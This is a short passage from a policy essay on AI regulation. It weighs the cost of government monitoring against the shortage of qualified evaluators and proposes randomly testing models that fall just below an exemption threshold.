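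The cost of monitoring is a weaker objection than the shortage of qualified evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, by Brundage and colleagues' account, and does much more than a threshold review would need. That is about 1% of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2025. Qualified evaluators, however, would have to spend part of their time on smaller models that are probably harmless instead of the newest and largest ones. An office could limit this by testing a random sample of exempt models each year and concentrating on sizes just below the threshold, where dangerous models are probably most common. A government that cannot do even that much testing should not treat exemption as evidence that a model is safe.
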